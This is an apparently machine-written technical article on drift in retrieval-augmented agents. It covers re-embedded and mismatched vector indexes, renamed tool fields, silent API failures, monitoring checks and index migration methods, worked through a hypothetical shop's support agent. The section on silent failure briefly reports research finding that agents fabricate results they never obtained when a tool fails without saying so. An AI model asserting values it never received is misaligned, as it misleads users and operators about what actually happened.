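# Input and dependency drift in retrieval-augmented agents: re-embedded indexes, renamed tool fields and shifting user populations

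## Retrieval-augmented agents and the parts they depend on

A retrieval-augmented agent is a program, built around a large language model, that looks up documents before it answers and calls software tools to read or change records. Companies use these agents in customer support and on internal help desks, where the right answer is in private documents or a database and the model could not have learned it in training. Answering from retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a preparatory stage in which software splits the documents into chunks and stores a numerical representation of each. When a question arrives, the system fetches the matching chunks, adds them to the model's prompt and generates an answer.

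Operators usually test an agent before release with the documents, tools and users it has at that time, and all of these keep changing afterwards. Drift is a change, after testing, in what an agent receives or depends on, while the agent's own code and prompt stay the same. Input drift is a change in the language, region, topics or mix of users' requests. Dependency drift is a change in a component the agent relies on, such as the model that represents texts as numbers, the store of documents, or a tool. Either can lower the share of right answers without producing an error message.

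### One request through a support agent

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen appliances. Its support agent can search a help centre of 700 articles, split into about 3,000 passages, and can look up orders through a tool. On 7 October a customer, Maria, writes that the kettle from order 48213 came with a cracked lid, and asks whether she can still return it.

1. The language model writes a search query, perhaps "return period damaged item". A second, smaller model, the embedding model, converts the query into a list of numbers.
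2. The index compares that list with the stored lists for all passages and returns the ten nearest. One of them gives customers 60 days from delivery to return damaged goods.
3. The agent's code puts the ten passages into the prompt and the language model reads them. The rule turns on the delivery date, which no help article contains.
4. The model calls the order tool, filling in two named fields: Maria's email address and the order number.
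5. The order server returns a record: one kettle, delivered on 2 September.
6. The model reads the record, counts 35 days and tells Maria that she has until 1 November.

If the search had returned only the passage on ordinary returns, with its 30-day limit, Maria would have got a polite but wrong "no". The same would have happened if the order server had sent back a different order of hers, delivered in June.

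Real requests often go through these steps many times. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public benchmark much like the shop. It simulates a bank with 698 support documents, a search tool that returns ten documents per query, and tools that change customer accounts. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. One tested model ran 18.5 searches per task.

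### Embeddings, indexes and recall

An embedding is the list of numbers (a vector) by which a model represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness for text is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If Maria's query has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the passage on damaged goods has (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on descaling with the vector (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The comparison is valid only if the same embedding model produced both vectors.

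The index is the set of stored document vectors together with the structure that makes them quick to search. A computer can compare a query with every one of 3,000 passages, but doing this for many millions takes too long, so production systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster but a little less accurate because it can miss true neighbours. According to Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, the most established method is a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), the default in PostgreSQL, Elasticsearch and several dedicated vector databases. It links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at an entry point, moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the query, and stops when no link leads any closer. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes the layers that make the graph hierarchical: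 the search finds the best point it can in one layer, then continues from there in the layer below. Another family of approximate methods, the inverted-file index, groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the few clusters nearest the query.

Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first k results. If four passages in the help centre are relevant to Maria's question and three of them are among the ten returned, Recall@10 is 0.75. Papers on search algorithms use the same name for the share of the k truly nearest vectors that an approximate search finds. The difference matters for drift because an index full of badly matched vectors can score a perfect 1 in the algorithmic sense while returning no relevant passages. Low algorithmic recall does less harm. Dimitropoulos lowered it from 1.0 to 0.4 on five question-answering and retrieval datasets, and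 the quality of the generated answers did not fall, since the substitutes were about as close to the query as the neighbours they replaced.

### Tools and their schemas

A tool schema is the machine-readable statement of a tool's name, its input fields and their types. The shop's order tool might have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "find_order",
  "description": "Returns one order of a customer. Without an order number, returns the most recent order.",
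  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_email": { "type": "string" },
      "order_number": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_email"]
  }
}
```

A tool's description matters as much as its types. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) point out in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* that a language model picks a tool by reading its plain-language description, and that a poor description can make a tool ambiguous to the model even if any engineer would find it obvious.

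The shop could write this schema into the agent's own code, but agents increasingly receive their schemas from servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools to an agent, along with their schemas and descriptions. The agent's client software sends a `tools/list` request to learn which tools exist and a `tools/call` request to use one. Whoever runs the server therefore controls the definitions, and may not be the team that tested the agent. According to the MCP documentation, the set of tools may change over time. Servers that support change notices should send them, but only to clients that have subscribed. Since the Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July, tool lists have also carried an expiry time so that clients can store them. Until a stored list expires, an agent may use a definition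 that the server has already replaced.

### What a test score is conditional on

Before release, the shop collects 500 past requests and has its staff write down the right answer to each. This sample is its reference set. The agent gets 458 right, or 91.6%. That figure estimates an average:

A = Σ P(x) · P(y∣x) · Q(y∣x; M, E, I, T)

The sum runs over every request x and every answer y, where x includes the order record the request concerns. P(x) is the frequency of request x. P(y∣x) is the probability that y is the right answer to x, usually 0 or 1. Q is the probability that the agent gives answer y, and it depends on the language model with its prompt (M), the embedding model (E), the index (I) and the tools (T). In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) similarly treats a deployed system's response as a draw from a conditional distribution that reflects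 the model, the retrieval system and the deployment conditions. Xie also conditions on everything earlier in the interaction, which the formula here leaves out.

| Change after testing | In the shop | Term that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Sales start in Spain and Spanish requests multiply | P(x) |
| Dependency drift, embedding model | The shop re-embeds its articles: it computes their vectors again with a new model | E and I |
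| Dependency drift, index | A rebuild leaves out the articles on returns | I |
| Dependency drift, tool | The order server renames an input field | T |
| Change in the rules | The return period for damaged goods shrinks to 30 days | P(y∣x) |

Shi and colleagues found that an agent's score can change substantially when only the retrieval set-up changes. On the same banking tasks, Claude-4.5-Opus completed 18.3% when it searched with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, 24.7% when it could browse the same documents as files through a command line, and 39.7% when it was given the necessary documents directly. Changing only the embedding model had smaller effects. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning went from 8.3% to 12.4% with Qwen3-embedding-8B, but on 97 tasks a gap of four points may be noise, and the other embedding models they tried brought no significant gain. Newer systems do much better on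 the benchmark, with a top score of 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page.

Recall also depends on the queries the model writes. With text-embedding-3-large behind the search tool, Claude-4.5-Opus retrieved 57% of the necessary documents at some point in a task, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved 28%. Both models searched the same index but wrote different queries.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

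Statisticians sort changes in the first two terms of the formula into three kinds.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer to each input stays the same. Suppose 90% of the shop's reference set is in English, where the agent is right 94% of the time, and 10% is in Spanish, where it is right 70% of the time. The average is the 91.6% above. After the Spanish launch, half the requests are in Spanish, and the same agent with the same index and tools averages 82%.

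In label shift, the frequencies of the right answers change, but customers with a given problem still describe it the same way. Suppose many customers write only that their kettle no longer heats, and the right reply is to descale it in 90% of cases and replace it in the other 10%. Then a faulty batch makes replacement cases nine times as common. The message is the same as before and the order record doesn't show the batch, but the two replies are now equally likely to be right. An agent that always recommends descaling drops from 90% to 50% accuracy on this message.

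Concept shift means that the right answer to the same input changes. When the shop cuts the return period for damaged goods from 60 days to 30, the right answer to Maria's message of 7 October becomes "no", although her request and the agent's components are unchanged. Whether the agent follows the new rule depends on somebody rewriting the help article and the index being updated with the new text.

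Label shift and concept shift can be hard to tell apart on an ambiguous message, because in both the best reply to the same words changes. A larger problem is that the scheme leaves out E, I and T. Xie notes that older work on "concept drift" usually dealt with changes in the data or in the relation between inputs and labels, whereas in a deployed language-model system the change may equally be in the retrieval system or the tools. A shop that monitored only its incoming requests could detect the Spanish launch but not a renamed field on the order server.

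### Loud and silent failure

Some failures give the agent an explicit error, as when the order server is down and the call times out. MCP defines protocol errors, which report a fault in the structure of the request, and tool execution errors, which report problems such as a date in the wrong format. Tool execution errors come back as a flagged result so that the model can correct the call and try again.

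A silent failure is a call that succeeds and returns well-formed data that are wrong for the request. Suppose the order server renames `order_number` to `order_ref`, but the agent still sends the old name. The server ignores the unrecognised field and, without an order number, returns Maria's most recent order, a toaster delivered last week. The reply carries HTTP status 200, the code for success. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten ignored at least one such name and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Eleven of the 15 had at least one silent failure when dropped filter values and shortened result pages were also counted. Scientific databases may not be typical of commercial order systems,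 and the researchers chose which mistakes to test. The results therefore show that silent failures are common among public interfaces, but they are little guide to how often an agent encounters one.

Definitions of silent failure vary somewhat. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) also counts incomplete or ambiguous results if nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or user, so a shortened list with a clear notice would not qualify. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) applies the term to the agent's own behavior when it asserts a result it never obtained. The two are connected, since *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool's reply states it, and invent values mostly when nothing does.

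Ordinary monitoring misses silent failures because it measures whether calls complete. Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends watching latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full a service is). It classes a success code with the wrong content as an error, but says that only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content, whereas a load balancer, which spreads requests over servers, catches most outright failures. In the shop, the call that fetched the toaster was fast and returned 200, so uptime, latency and error rate all look healthy. Counting the call as an error would require the right answer to Maria's question, which live requests don't include.

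Document search rarely fails with a visible error. A nearest-neighbour search returns the k closest vectors, however far they are from the query. If a rebuild has dropped every article on returns, Maria's query still retrieves ten passages, on warranties, delivery times and replacement lids, and the language model can write a fluent reply from them. An operator can set a minimum similarity below which the search returns nothing, but that threshold is fitted to one embedding model, and a new model may need a different one.

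## What goes wrong when an index is re-embedded or rebuilt

If one embedding model produced the query's vector and another produced the stored vectors, a nearest-neighbour search can still return passages. It raises no error as long as the vectors have the same number of dimensions, but the passages may have little to do with the question. A rebuild can also make retrieval worse when the model hasn't changed, if it alters the passages' text, their labels or the index structure that the search follows.

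### Why vectors from two models cannot be compared

Training settles the angles between an embedding model's vectors but leaves the direction of the axes largely to chance. Take a rotation R, for which RᵀR = I. Applying it to every vector leaves every similarity as it was:

(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v

So two models could rank all passages identically for every query and still give each text completely different numbers.

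Suppose the shop's old model puts passage A, the rule on damaged goods, at (1, 0) and passage B, on descaling, at (0, 1). Maria's query lies near A, at (0.90, 0.44). The new model rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x) and the query moves to (−0.44, 0.90). All these vectors have length 1, apart from rounding, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product.

| Query | Stored vectors | Score of A | Score of B | First result |
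|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Both old | 0.90 | 0.44 | A |
| New model | Both old | −0.44 | 0.90 | B |
| New model | Only A re-embedded | 0.90 | 0.90 | Tie |
| New model | Only B re-embedded | −0.44 | 0.44 | B |
| New model | Both re-embedded | 0.90 | 0.44 | A |

In the second row, the wrong passage scores 0.90, as high as the correct match did before the upgrade, so it would pass a minimum-similarity threshold. In the third row, A's new vector, (0, 1), is the same as B's old one, so the two passages would get the same score for any query.

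Real models differ by more than a rotation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, took 14 pairs of different embedding models and looked for the rotation that best carried one model's document vectors onto the other's. They scored the fit as

κ = 1 − ‖R(X_new) − X_old‖ / ‖X_old‖

where X_new and X_old hold the two models' vectors for the same documents. A pure rotation would give κ = 1, and κ = 0 means that the remaining error is as large as the vectors themselves. The 14 pairs scored between −0.09 and 0.44. When the researchers rotated the new model's queries in this way and searched the old index with them, they got between 6% and 98% of the new model's recall, with a median of 60%.

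Search should do worse when a mismatch is left unrepaired. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) measured this by embedding queries with one text model, MPNet, and searching an index built with another, MiniLM. On three text datasets, the search achieved 59% to 72% of the recall of a fully re-embedded index, though I would not rely on those figures. It achieved only 21% when the old index held averages of GloVe word vectors, a much older technique.

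MiniLM's vectors have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768, so comparing them directly requires padding or projection first, and the result depends on that choice. The standard AG-News training set has only 120,000 articles, so a database of a million items drawn from it must contain many repeats. Still, a mismatch that leaves some results intact is harder to notice than a total collapse, because the agent keeps answering some questions correctly.

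### How a mismatch reaches live users

The easiest mistake is to upgrade the query encoder, the model that converts queries into vectors, before re-embedding the index. Switching the encoder can take one line of configuration, whereas re-embedding hundreds of millions of documents takes days of accelerator time, according to Zhao and colleagues. The database will normally reject the new queries if the old and new models produce vectors of different dimensions, but it will accept them if the dimensions match, even if the vectors are incompatible. According to Google's *Embeddings* guide, gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 both produce 3,072-dimensional vectors by default, but their spaces are incompatible, so anyone who upgrades must re-embed all existing data.

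Differences in how software calls a model can cause smaller mismatches. The older Google model takes the purpose of an embedding, such as document search, as a separate parameter. The newer one expects it in the text, with one format for queries and another for documents, and Google warns developers to use these formats consistently. The older model also leaves vectors with fewer than 3,072 dimensions unnormalised, so their lengths differ from 1. An index that ranks by dot product then favours longer vectors. Suppose two passages have cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 with a query, and their vectors have lengths of 0.85 and 0.95. If the query vector has length 1, the dot products are 0.68 and 0.71, so the less similar passage ranks first.

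Re-embedding can also stop halfway. Neo4j's *Migrate to a new embedding model*, a guide to the graph database's agent-memory library, describes several ways to end up with a mixed index. The library keeps vectors on six kinds of record, and a script that converts one kind leaves the other five on the old model. Deleting the search index leaves the vectors on the records until something overwrites them. The library checks dimensions when it connects, but it doesn't check which model produced each vector. If an operator restores the old model's settings after a partial conversion, the converted records become the mismatched ones.

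In a mixed index, the unconverted passages tend to disappear from the results. If the two spaces were related by a random rotation, the similarity between a new query and an old vector would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for vectors of d numbers. At 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, far below the score of a good match. Suppose the shop's script stops after 1,800 of 3,000 passages, and the rule on damaged goods is in the remaining 1,200. Maria's query then retrieves the closest converted passages, perhaps on ordinary returns, and the agent gives her the 30-day limit.

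A provider can force a migration by shutting down an embedding model. Google announced on 3 December 2025 that it would shut down text-embedding-004, and did so six weeks later. Developers then got "not found" errors, as they reported in the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*. A hasty repair can replace this visible failure with one that produces no error. If a developer puts a new model's name in the code and sets its output to the old dimension, the search runs again, but it compares the new model's query vectors with the retired model's stored vectors. Both current Google models allow this because their output can be set to any size from 128 to 3,072 numbers.

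The forum's advice was to move to gemini-embedding-001. By June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 14 July as the earliest possible shutdown date for that model too, and recommended gemini-embedding-2 instead. Google's release notes up to 13 October record no such shutdown, and Google Cloud's *model versions* lists no retirement date for the model on that platform. A company that took the forum's advice may therefore have to re-embed everything a second time, on a date that depends on which Google service it uses.

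Rerouting requests from one embedding model to another is riskier than retiring the old model, because the requests keep succeeding. On 6 November 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview to gemini-embedding-2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. Those two models share an embedding space, so users didn't need to re-embed anything. Rerouting gemini-embedding-001 to gemini-embedding-2 in the same way could have broken every index built with the older model without causing an error.

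### Rebuilding with the same model

A rebuild is harmless if the model and the text stay the same. As a control, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt an HNSW graph over the same model's vectors with a different random seed, and Recall@10 was 0.8805 both times. A rebuild causes problems when the script prepares the text differently.

A rebuild can easily drop titles from the embedded text. Google recommends formatting documents for gemini-embedding-2 as a title followed by the text, with "none" where a document has no title. Suppose the shop's article "Damaged items" contains a passage that reads only "You have 60 days from delivery." The title shows that the passage is about damaged goods. If a new script leaves it out, the vector represents only a sentence about an unspecified 60-day period, and the search may no longer return the passage for Maria's query. Neo4j's guide has a similar requirement.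 The library embeds a user's stored preference as one string containing the category, the preference and any context, and a conversion script has to assemble the same string.

Chunk size matters because one vector must represent everything in a passage. If the shop doubles its passage length, the rule on damaged goods may end up in the same passage as the descaling instructions. Suppose the combined passage's vector is halfway between A and B, at (0.71, 0.71). For a query that points straight at A, the passage containing the answer used to score 1. The combined passage scores 0.71, so any other passage that scores higher now ranks above it. The text is still in the index, but it may no longer appear in the first ten results.

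Longer passages can also exceed the model's input limit, which is 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for gemini-embedding-001 and 8,192 for gemini-embedding-2. When the newer model embeds a PDF, it uses 258 tokens for the image of each page. A six-page manual uses 1,548 tokens for images, which leaves 6,644 for text. Google's system silently cuts off any text beyond that, so a search can't match a warranty clause on the last page if the clause was cut.

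### Old passages and renamed labels

An index is a copy of the documents and can become out of date. A synchronisation job that handles new and edited articles but ignores deletions will leave withdrawn articles in the search results. Edits can also leave old text behind. If the returns article goes from four passages to three and the job overwrites only passages 1 to 3, the old fourth passage stays in the index.

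This is serious when the surviving passage contains a rule that has changed. After the shop cuts the period for damaged goods from 60 days to 30, the old and new passages may differ by a single number. Their vectors are nearly identical, so the same queries will probably retrieve both, and similarity doesn't show which is current. The language model has to choose between two contradictory rules. A date on each passage would help, provided the agent's code includes the date in the prompt.

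Passages usually carry metadata, such as region or status, that a search can filter on. If the agent filters on `region = "EU"` but a rebuild has renamed that field `market`, many databases return an empty list. The search raises no error, so the agent may tell Maria that the shop has no policy on damaged goods. A negative filter can instead return too much. If a database treats a missing field as "not equal", a filter meant to exclude archived articles lets them all through once `status` is renamed. Renamed fields in an agent's tools cause similar problems.

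### How search structures lose recall

Approximate search relies on shortcuts that fit the documents present when the index was built. As documents are added and removed, the shortcuts fit less well, even if every vector is correct.

Each cluster in an inverted-file index has a centre, computed when the index is built. New vectors join the cluster with the nearest centre, but in a simple implementation the centres don't move. Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 90 degrees, with the boundary between them at 45. The shop then starts selling espresso machines and adds ten passages about them, one at each whole degree from 40 to 50 except 45. These are the ten nearest neighbours of a query at 44 degrees. If the search examines only the nearest cluster, it finds the five passages below 45, and its algorithmic recall is 0.5. Examining both clusters would find all ten but take longer. Recomputing the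 centres could put the new passages in the same cluster.

Deletions weaken a clustered index less directly. A search that always examines the same number of clusters covers fewer live passages if some of those clusters have emptied out. As the index grows, a cluster that takes in most of the new documents becomes slow to search, and an operator who then searches fewer clusters to save time loses recall.

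In a graph index such as HNSW, a search can find a vector only if a path of links leads to it. If the only path to passage A runs through passage C, deleting C and its links makes A unreachable, although A is still stored. Many systems therefore keep deleted vectors in the graph for navigation and hide them from the results. But the search keeps a limited list of the best candidates found so far, which had 50 places in Vejendla's experiments. If hidden vectors take up places in that list, 45 of them would leave only five live candidates, too few for a request for ten.

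Adding vectors can also break paths. Each vector has a maximum number of links, so when a new vector connects to a neighbour already at its limit, the index drops one of that neighbour's links. If that was the last link to an older passage, the passage becomes unreachable. Frequent edits break more paths, because many systems treat an edit as a deletion followed by an insertion.

Dimitropoulos found that answers survive a large drop in algorithmic recall, but this is only partly reassuring because the result depended on close substitutes for the missed neighbours. The losses described here can affect particular documents, such as the articles on a new product line or a passage with no remaining links. If the only passage that gives the 60-day rule becomes unreachable, there may be no adequate substitute. Losing one passage in 3,000 this way will hardly change average recall over all queries.

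### Checks and what they miss

Operators have five fairly cheap ways to test an index, and the faults that each can detect differ considerably.

| Fault | Version record | Fixed texts re-embedded | Canary queries | Neighbour overlap | Approximate against exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New query encoder, old index | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Part of the index still on the old model | If each vector has a record | If the sample includes an affected text | If a canary's passage is affected | If a sampled query is affected | No |
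| Provider changes the model behind a name | No | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Different titles or chunk size | If recorded | No | If a canary's passage is affected | Yes | No |
| Outdated passage still served | No | No | If a canary targets it | No | No |
| Renamed metadata field | If recorded | No | If a canary uses the filter | If the queries use the filter | No |
| Worn clusters or graph links | No | No | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |

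A version record states how the index was built. Zhao and colleagues fixed such a contract for every model they tested, covering the prompt, the model's revision and technical settings such as how it combines the vectors of individual tokens. The shop's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "gemini-embedding-2",
  "dimensions": 3072,
  "document_format": "title: {title} | text: {content}",
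  "query_format": "task: search result | query: {content}",
  "normalised": true,
  "cleaning_version": "2026-09",
  "chunk_tokens": 300,
  "metadata_fields": ["article_id", "region", "status"]
}
```

At every query, the search service compares the index's build record, which names the embedding model, with its own settings and returns an error if they differ. This check takes almost no compute and catches mismatches that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, the record describes what the build script was supposed to do. If the script crashed halfway, the record may name the new model even though, for example, 40% of the vectors are still old. Attaching a record to each vector guards against this better than keeping one record for the whole index.

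Re-embedding fixed texts tests the vectors themselves. The operator takes the stored text of some passages, embeds it again with the model now serving queries, in the document format, and compares the result with the stored vector. The cosine similarity should be 1, apart from small numerical differences. If a share p of the index is wrong, a random sample of n passages contains at least one bad vector with probability

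1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of vectors are wrong, a sample of 20 passages has a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. A small index can be checked in full instead. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* gave the price of gemini-embedding-001 as $0.15 per million tokens, so re-embedding the shop's 3,000 passages at 300 tokens each would cost about 14 cents. Even a full check won't detect that passages have lost their titles, because each stored vector matches its shortened text.

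A canary query is a fixed query with a known correct result, which the operator runs repeatedly to check that the system still returns it. One of the shop's canaries could ask how long a customer has to return a damaged kettle, and pass if the passage with the current rule is among the first ten results. It should use the same search call as the agent's queries, including the filters. Neo4j recommends running labelled retrieval cases, including some for older records, after a migration and before restoring traffic. The older records would reveal whether the conversion covered only recent data. Some canaries should check that a result is absent. For example, a query about a withdrawn article should pass only if the search doesn't return that article.

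One passing canary is weak evidence that an index works. If a mismatched index still finds 60% of what it should, one canary has roughly a 60% chance of passing, while the chance that 20 independent canaries all pass is about 0.004%. A fault that affects few passages is harder to catch. If 1% of passages are unreachable, then by the formula above, 50 canaries that each depend on a different passage will include an affected one about 39% of the time. Canaries also need maintenance. If the shop changes its 60-day rule and the canary for it isn't updated, that canary will fail on a correct index and pass on an outdated one.

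To measure neighbour overlap, the operator saves the first ten results for a sample of real queries before a rebuild and counts how many reappear afterwards. This requires no labelled answers. If the model and documents are the same, nearly all results should reappear, and a drop means something else changed. If the chunk size changes, the operator has to compare articles instead of passages, because the old passages no longer exist.

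Overlap is much less informative when the model changes. Across ten pairs of text models, Zhao and colleagues found that 11% to 29% of the new model's first ten results were not in the old model's first 50. The pair with the most disagreement gained 0.025 in Recall@10 from the upgrade, while the pair with the least gained nothing. Low overlap after an upgrade may therefore reflect an improvement or a fault, and labelled queries are needed to tell which.

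Comparing approximate with exact search isolates errors caused by the search structure. The operator runs the same queries both ways over the same vectors, with the same filters, and calculates algorithmic recall. This is practical even for large collections. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a pass of 6,980 queries over a million passages took less than three minutes. The sample should include queries about recently added articles, since an average over all topics can hide poor recall on those articles. It also helps to search for each stored vector in turn, because an unreachable passage will be missing from the results for its own vector. With only 3,000 passages, the shop could avoid the problem by always using exact search. Neither search would reveal a mismatched model, though, as in the rotation example, where exact search also puts B first.

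None of the five checks finds outdated passages well, because these passages have valid vectors and often rank where they should. To find them, the operator has to compare the index with the source. This means listing the articles that should be in the index, with a fingerprint of each one's current text, and looking for passages whose article is not on the list or whose fingerprint is out of date. Counting records, which Neo4j also recommends after a migration, is quicker but can mislead, because the total is still right if a job has missed five new passages and kept five withdrawn ones.

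## Ways to move an index to a new embedding model

A company that changes embedding models has to keep its search working while most documents still have only the old model's vectors. The usual solution is to build a complete new index beside the old one and switch at the end. Two other methods use the new model sooner. An adapter converts the new model's query vectors into the old model's space, while window re-ranking retrieves candidates from the old index and scores them with the new model. A company that trains its own embedding model can also train it to work with the old vectors.

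Re-embedding the shop's 3,000 passages costs a few cents, so rebuilding the index is the obvious choice. The other methods suit much larger collections. Vejendla estimates that re-embedding 100 million items takes two to four days on one A100 GPU, and a billion items takes three to six weeks.

### Building a second index

Engineers call this a blue-green rebuild. The old version serves users while the new one fills up beside it. Two vector database companies, Qdrant and Zilliz (2026), in *Migrate to a New Embedding Model*, give similar instructions:

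1. The operator creates an empty index with the new model's number of dimensions and similarity measure.
2. The program that saves articles starts to embed every new or edited article with both models, and writes each vector to the matching index.
3. A background job embeds the existing passages with the new model and adds them to the new index. It skips passages that are already there, so it can't overwrite a fresh edit with older text.
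4. The operator compares the new index with the source documents and runs labelled queries through both indexes.
5. Queries switch to the new model and the new index together, at first for a small share of traffic.
6. The old index keeps receiving updates for a while in case the operator has to switch back. After that, the operator deletes it.

Deletions can go wrong in step 3. If the shop withdraws an article after the background job has read it but before the job has written it to the new index, the delete request has no effect there, and the job then adds the withdrawn article. Qdrant advises operators to pause deletions and partial updates or write extra code to handle them. Storing the old and new vectors on the same record avoids the problem, because deleting the record removes both. It also avoids storing the text twice, but in Qdrant it works only if the operator created the collection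 with named vectors.

Documents may also change after the job has read them. Zilliz tells operators to record when the job read the source and later re-embed everything that has changed since then. Every document must then either have a new vector or appear on a list of known exceptions. In the guide's example, 9,999,850 of 10 million documents have new vectors and the other 150 are on the list.

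An application can refer to an index by an alias, and Zilliz's *Manage Aliases* describes how to move the alias to the new index in a single step. But the alias doesn't control which model embeds the queries. If the query model changes ten minutes after the alias moves, the agent spends those ten minutes comparing vectors from different models. Zilliz's migration guide therefore treats the query model and its matching vectors as one profile, so that both switch together. It also tells operators to recalibrate any minimum-similarity threshold.

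Until the switch, users get the old model's results, so search is no worse than before. But it also doesn't improve until then, and meanwhile the company stores two sets of vectors and embeds every update twice.

### Translating queries with an adapter

An adapter is a small function g that takes the new model's vector for a query and estimates the vector the old model would have produced. The system then searches the old index with that estimate. In the rotation example, an adapter would turn Maria's query from (−0.44, 0.90) back to (0.90, 0.44), and the search would again return the rule on damaged goods first.

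To train the adapter, the operator needs a sample of documents with vectors from both models. Let aⱼ be the old vector of document j and bⱼ the new one. Vejendla chooses the g that minimises the average squared error over n documents:

L = (1/n) Σ ‖g(bⱼ) − aⱼ‖²

He tested three forms of g:

| Form | g(x) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rx, with RᵀR = I | Rotates or reflects all vectors in the same way |
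| Low-rank affine | UVᵀx + t | Reduces x to 64 numbers, expands them again and adds a fixed shift |
| Small residual network | x + W₂σ(W₁x + c₁) + c₂ | Adds a nonlinear correction from a network with 256 hidden units |

The Procrustes form has an exact solution. If the columns of A and B hold the old and new vectors, and ABᵀ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. Vejendla trained the other two by gradient descent and added a learned scaling factor for each output dimension. The residual network took about a minute to train on one GPU.

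In his text experiments, he replaced MiniLM with MPNet on the AG-News, DBpedia-14 and Emotion datasets. For each dataset, he built a database of a million items, trained adapters on 20,000 document pairs and used 10,000 held-out documents as queries. The Procrustes adapter achieved 95% to 97% of the Recall@10 of a fully re-embedded index, and the residual network achieved 98% to 99%. On AG-News, 5,000 pairs were enough for more than 97%. When he replaced GloVe word vectors with MPNet, the best adapter achieved only 71.5%. All the adapters added less than 10 microseconds per text query.

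Vejendla also reports that an adapter cuts computation more than a hundredfold, from about 100 GPU-hours for re-embedding a million items to half a GPU-hour. But another table in the same paper puts the re-embedding at 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour, which would nearly eliminate the saving for an index of that size.

### Why two papers disagree about adapters

Zhao and colleagues got much worse results. In one test, they upgraded an index of a million web passages from MiniLM to bge-base. Recall@10 was 0.8335 with the old model and 0.8805 with the new one, so an adapter has to keep 94.7% of the new model's recall (0.8335 / 0.8805) just to match the old model. The Procrustes adapter kept 46.8%. The best of the five adapter families tested, which included Procrustes, a full affine map and a rank-128 map, kept 64%.

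The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Vejendla compares the adapter with the new model and reports no score for the old model searching its own index. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the old model, because a company can keep using the old model until the index is rebuilt. In their 12 upgrades, the old model had 91.9% to 99.2% of the new one's recall, so an adapter that recovers 95% to 99% can easily be worse than keeping the old model during the rebuild. On one pair of code-search models, the Procrustes adapter kept 98.0%, in line with Vejendla's figures, but the old model had 99.9%.

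The choice of models may explain some of the difference between 64% and 99%, since no pair appears in both papers. The baseline can't explain it, because both figures are shares of the new model's recall. MiniLM and MPNet both come from the SentenceTransformers library, whose developers fine-tuned them on the same collection of sentence pairs, so their vectors may be unusually easy to align. Zhao and colleagues paired MiniLM with five text models from other developers, and the best adapter for each kept between 50% and 79% of the new model's recall. Adapters beat the old model in only one of the 15 pairs they tested, a small and a large version of Qwen3-Embedding. The best adapter for that pair gained 0.0044 in Recall@10, about a tenth of what the full upgrade would bring.

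The papers also define a relevant document differently. Zhao and colleagues used people's judgments of which passages answer a question. Vejendla counted a document as relevant if the new model ranked it among the query's nearest neighbours, so his score measures agreement with the new model. His queries were also whole documents like those in the database, whereas people's questions to an agent are usually shorter than the passages that answer them.

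This definition makes the high scores puzzling. The training loss pulls each adapted query towards the old model's vector, so a perfect adapter would return exactly what the old model returned. Its score on Vejendla's measure would be the overlap between the two models' first ten results. For MiniLM and bge-base, Zhao and colleagues found that 21.5% of the new model's first ten results were outside the old model's first 50, so a perfect adapter would score at most 78.5%. A score of 99% suggests that MiniLM and MPNet return almost the same results on Vejendla's data, possibly because it contains repeated items. The AG-News database must hold about eight copies of each article, so if both models agree on the nearest article, about eight of the ten results match.

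For an agent that answers people's questions, I would give more weight to Zhao and colleagues' results, because their test is closer to that task and their baseline matches the choice an operator faces. Even a very good adapter mostly reproduces the old model's search results, so it brings little of the improvement the company is upgrading to get.

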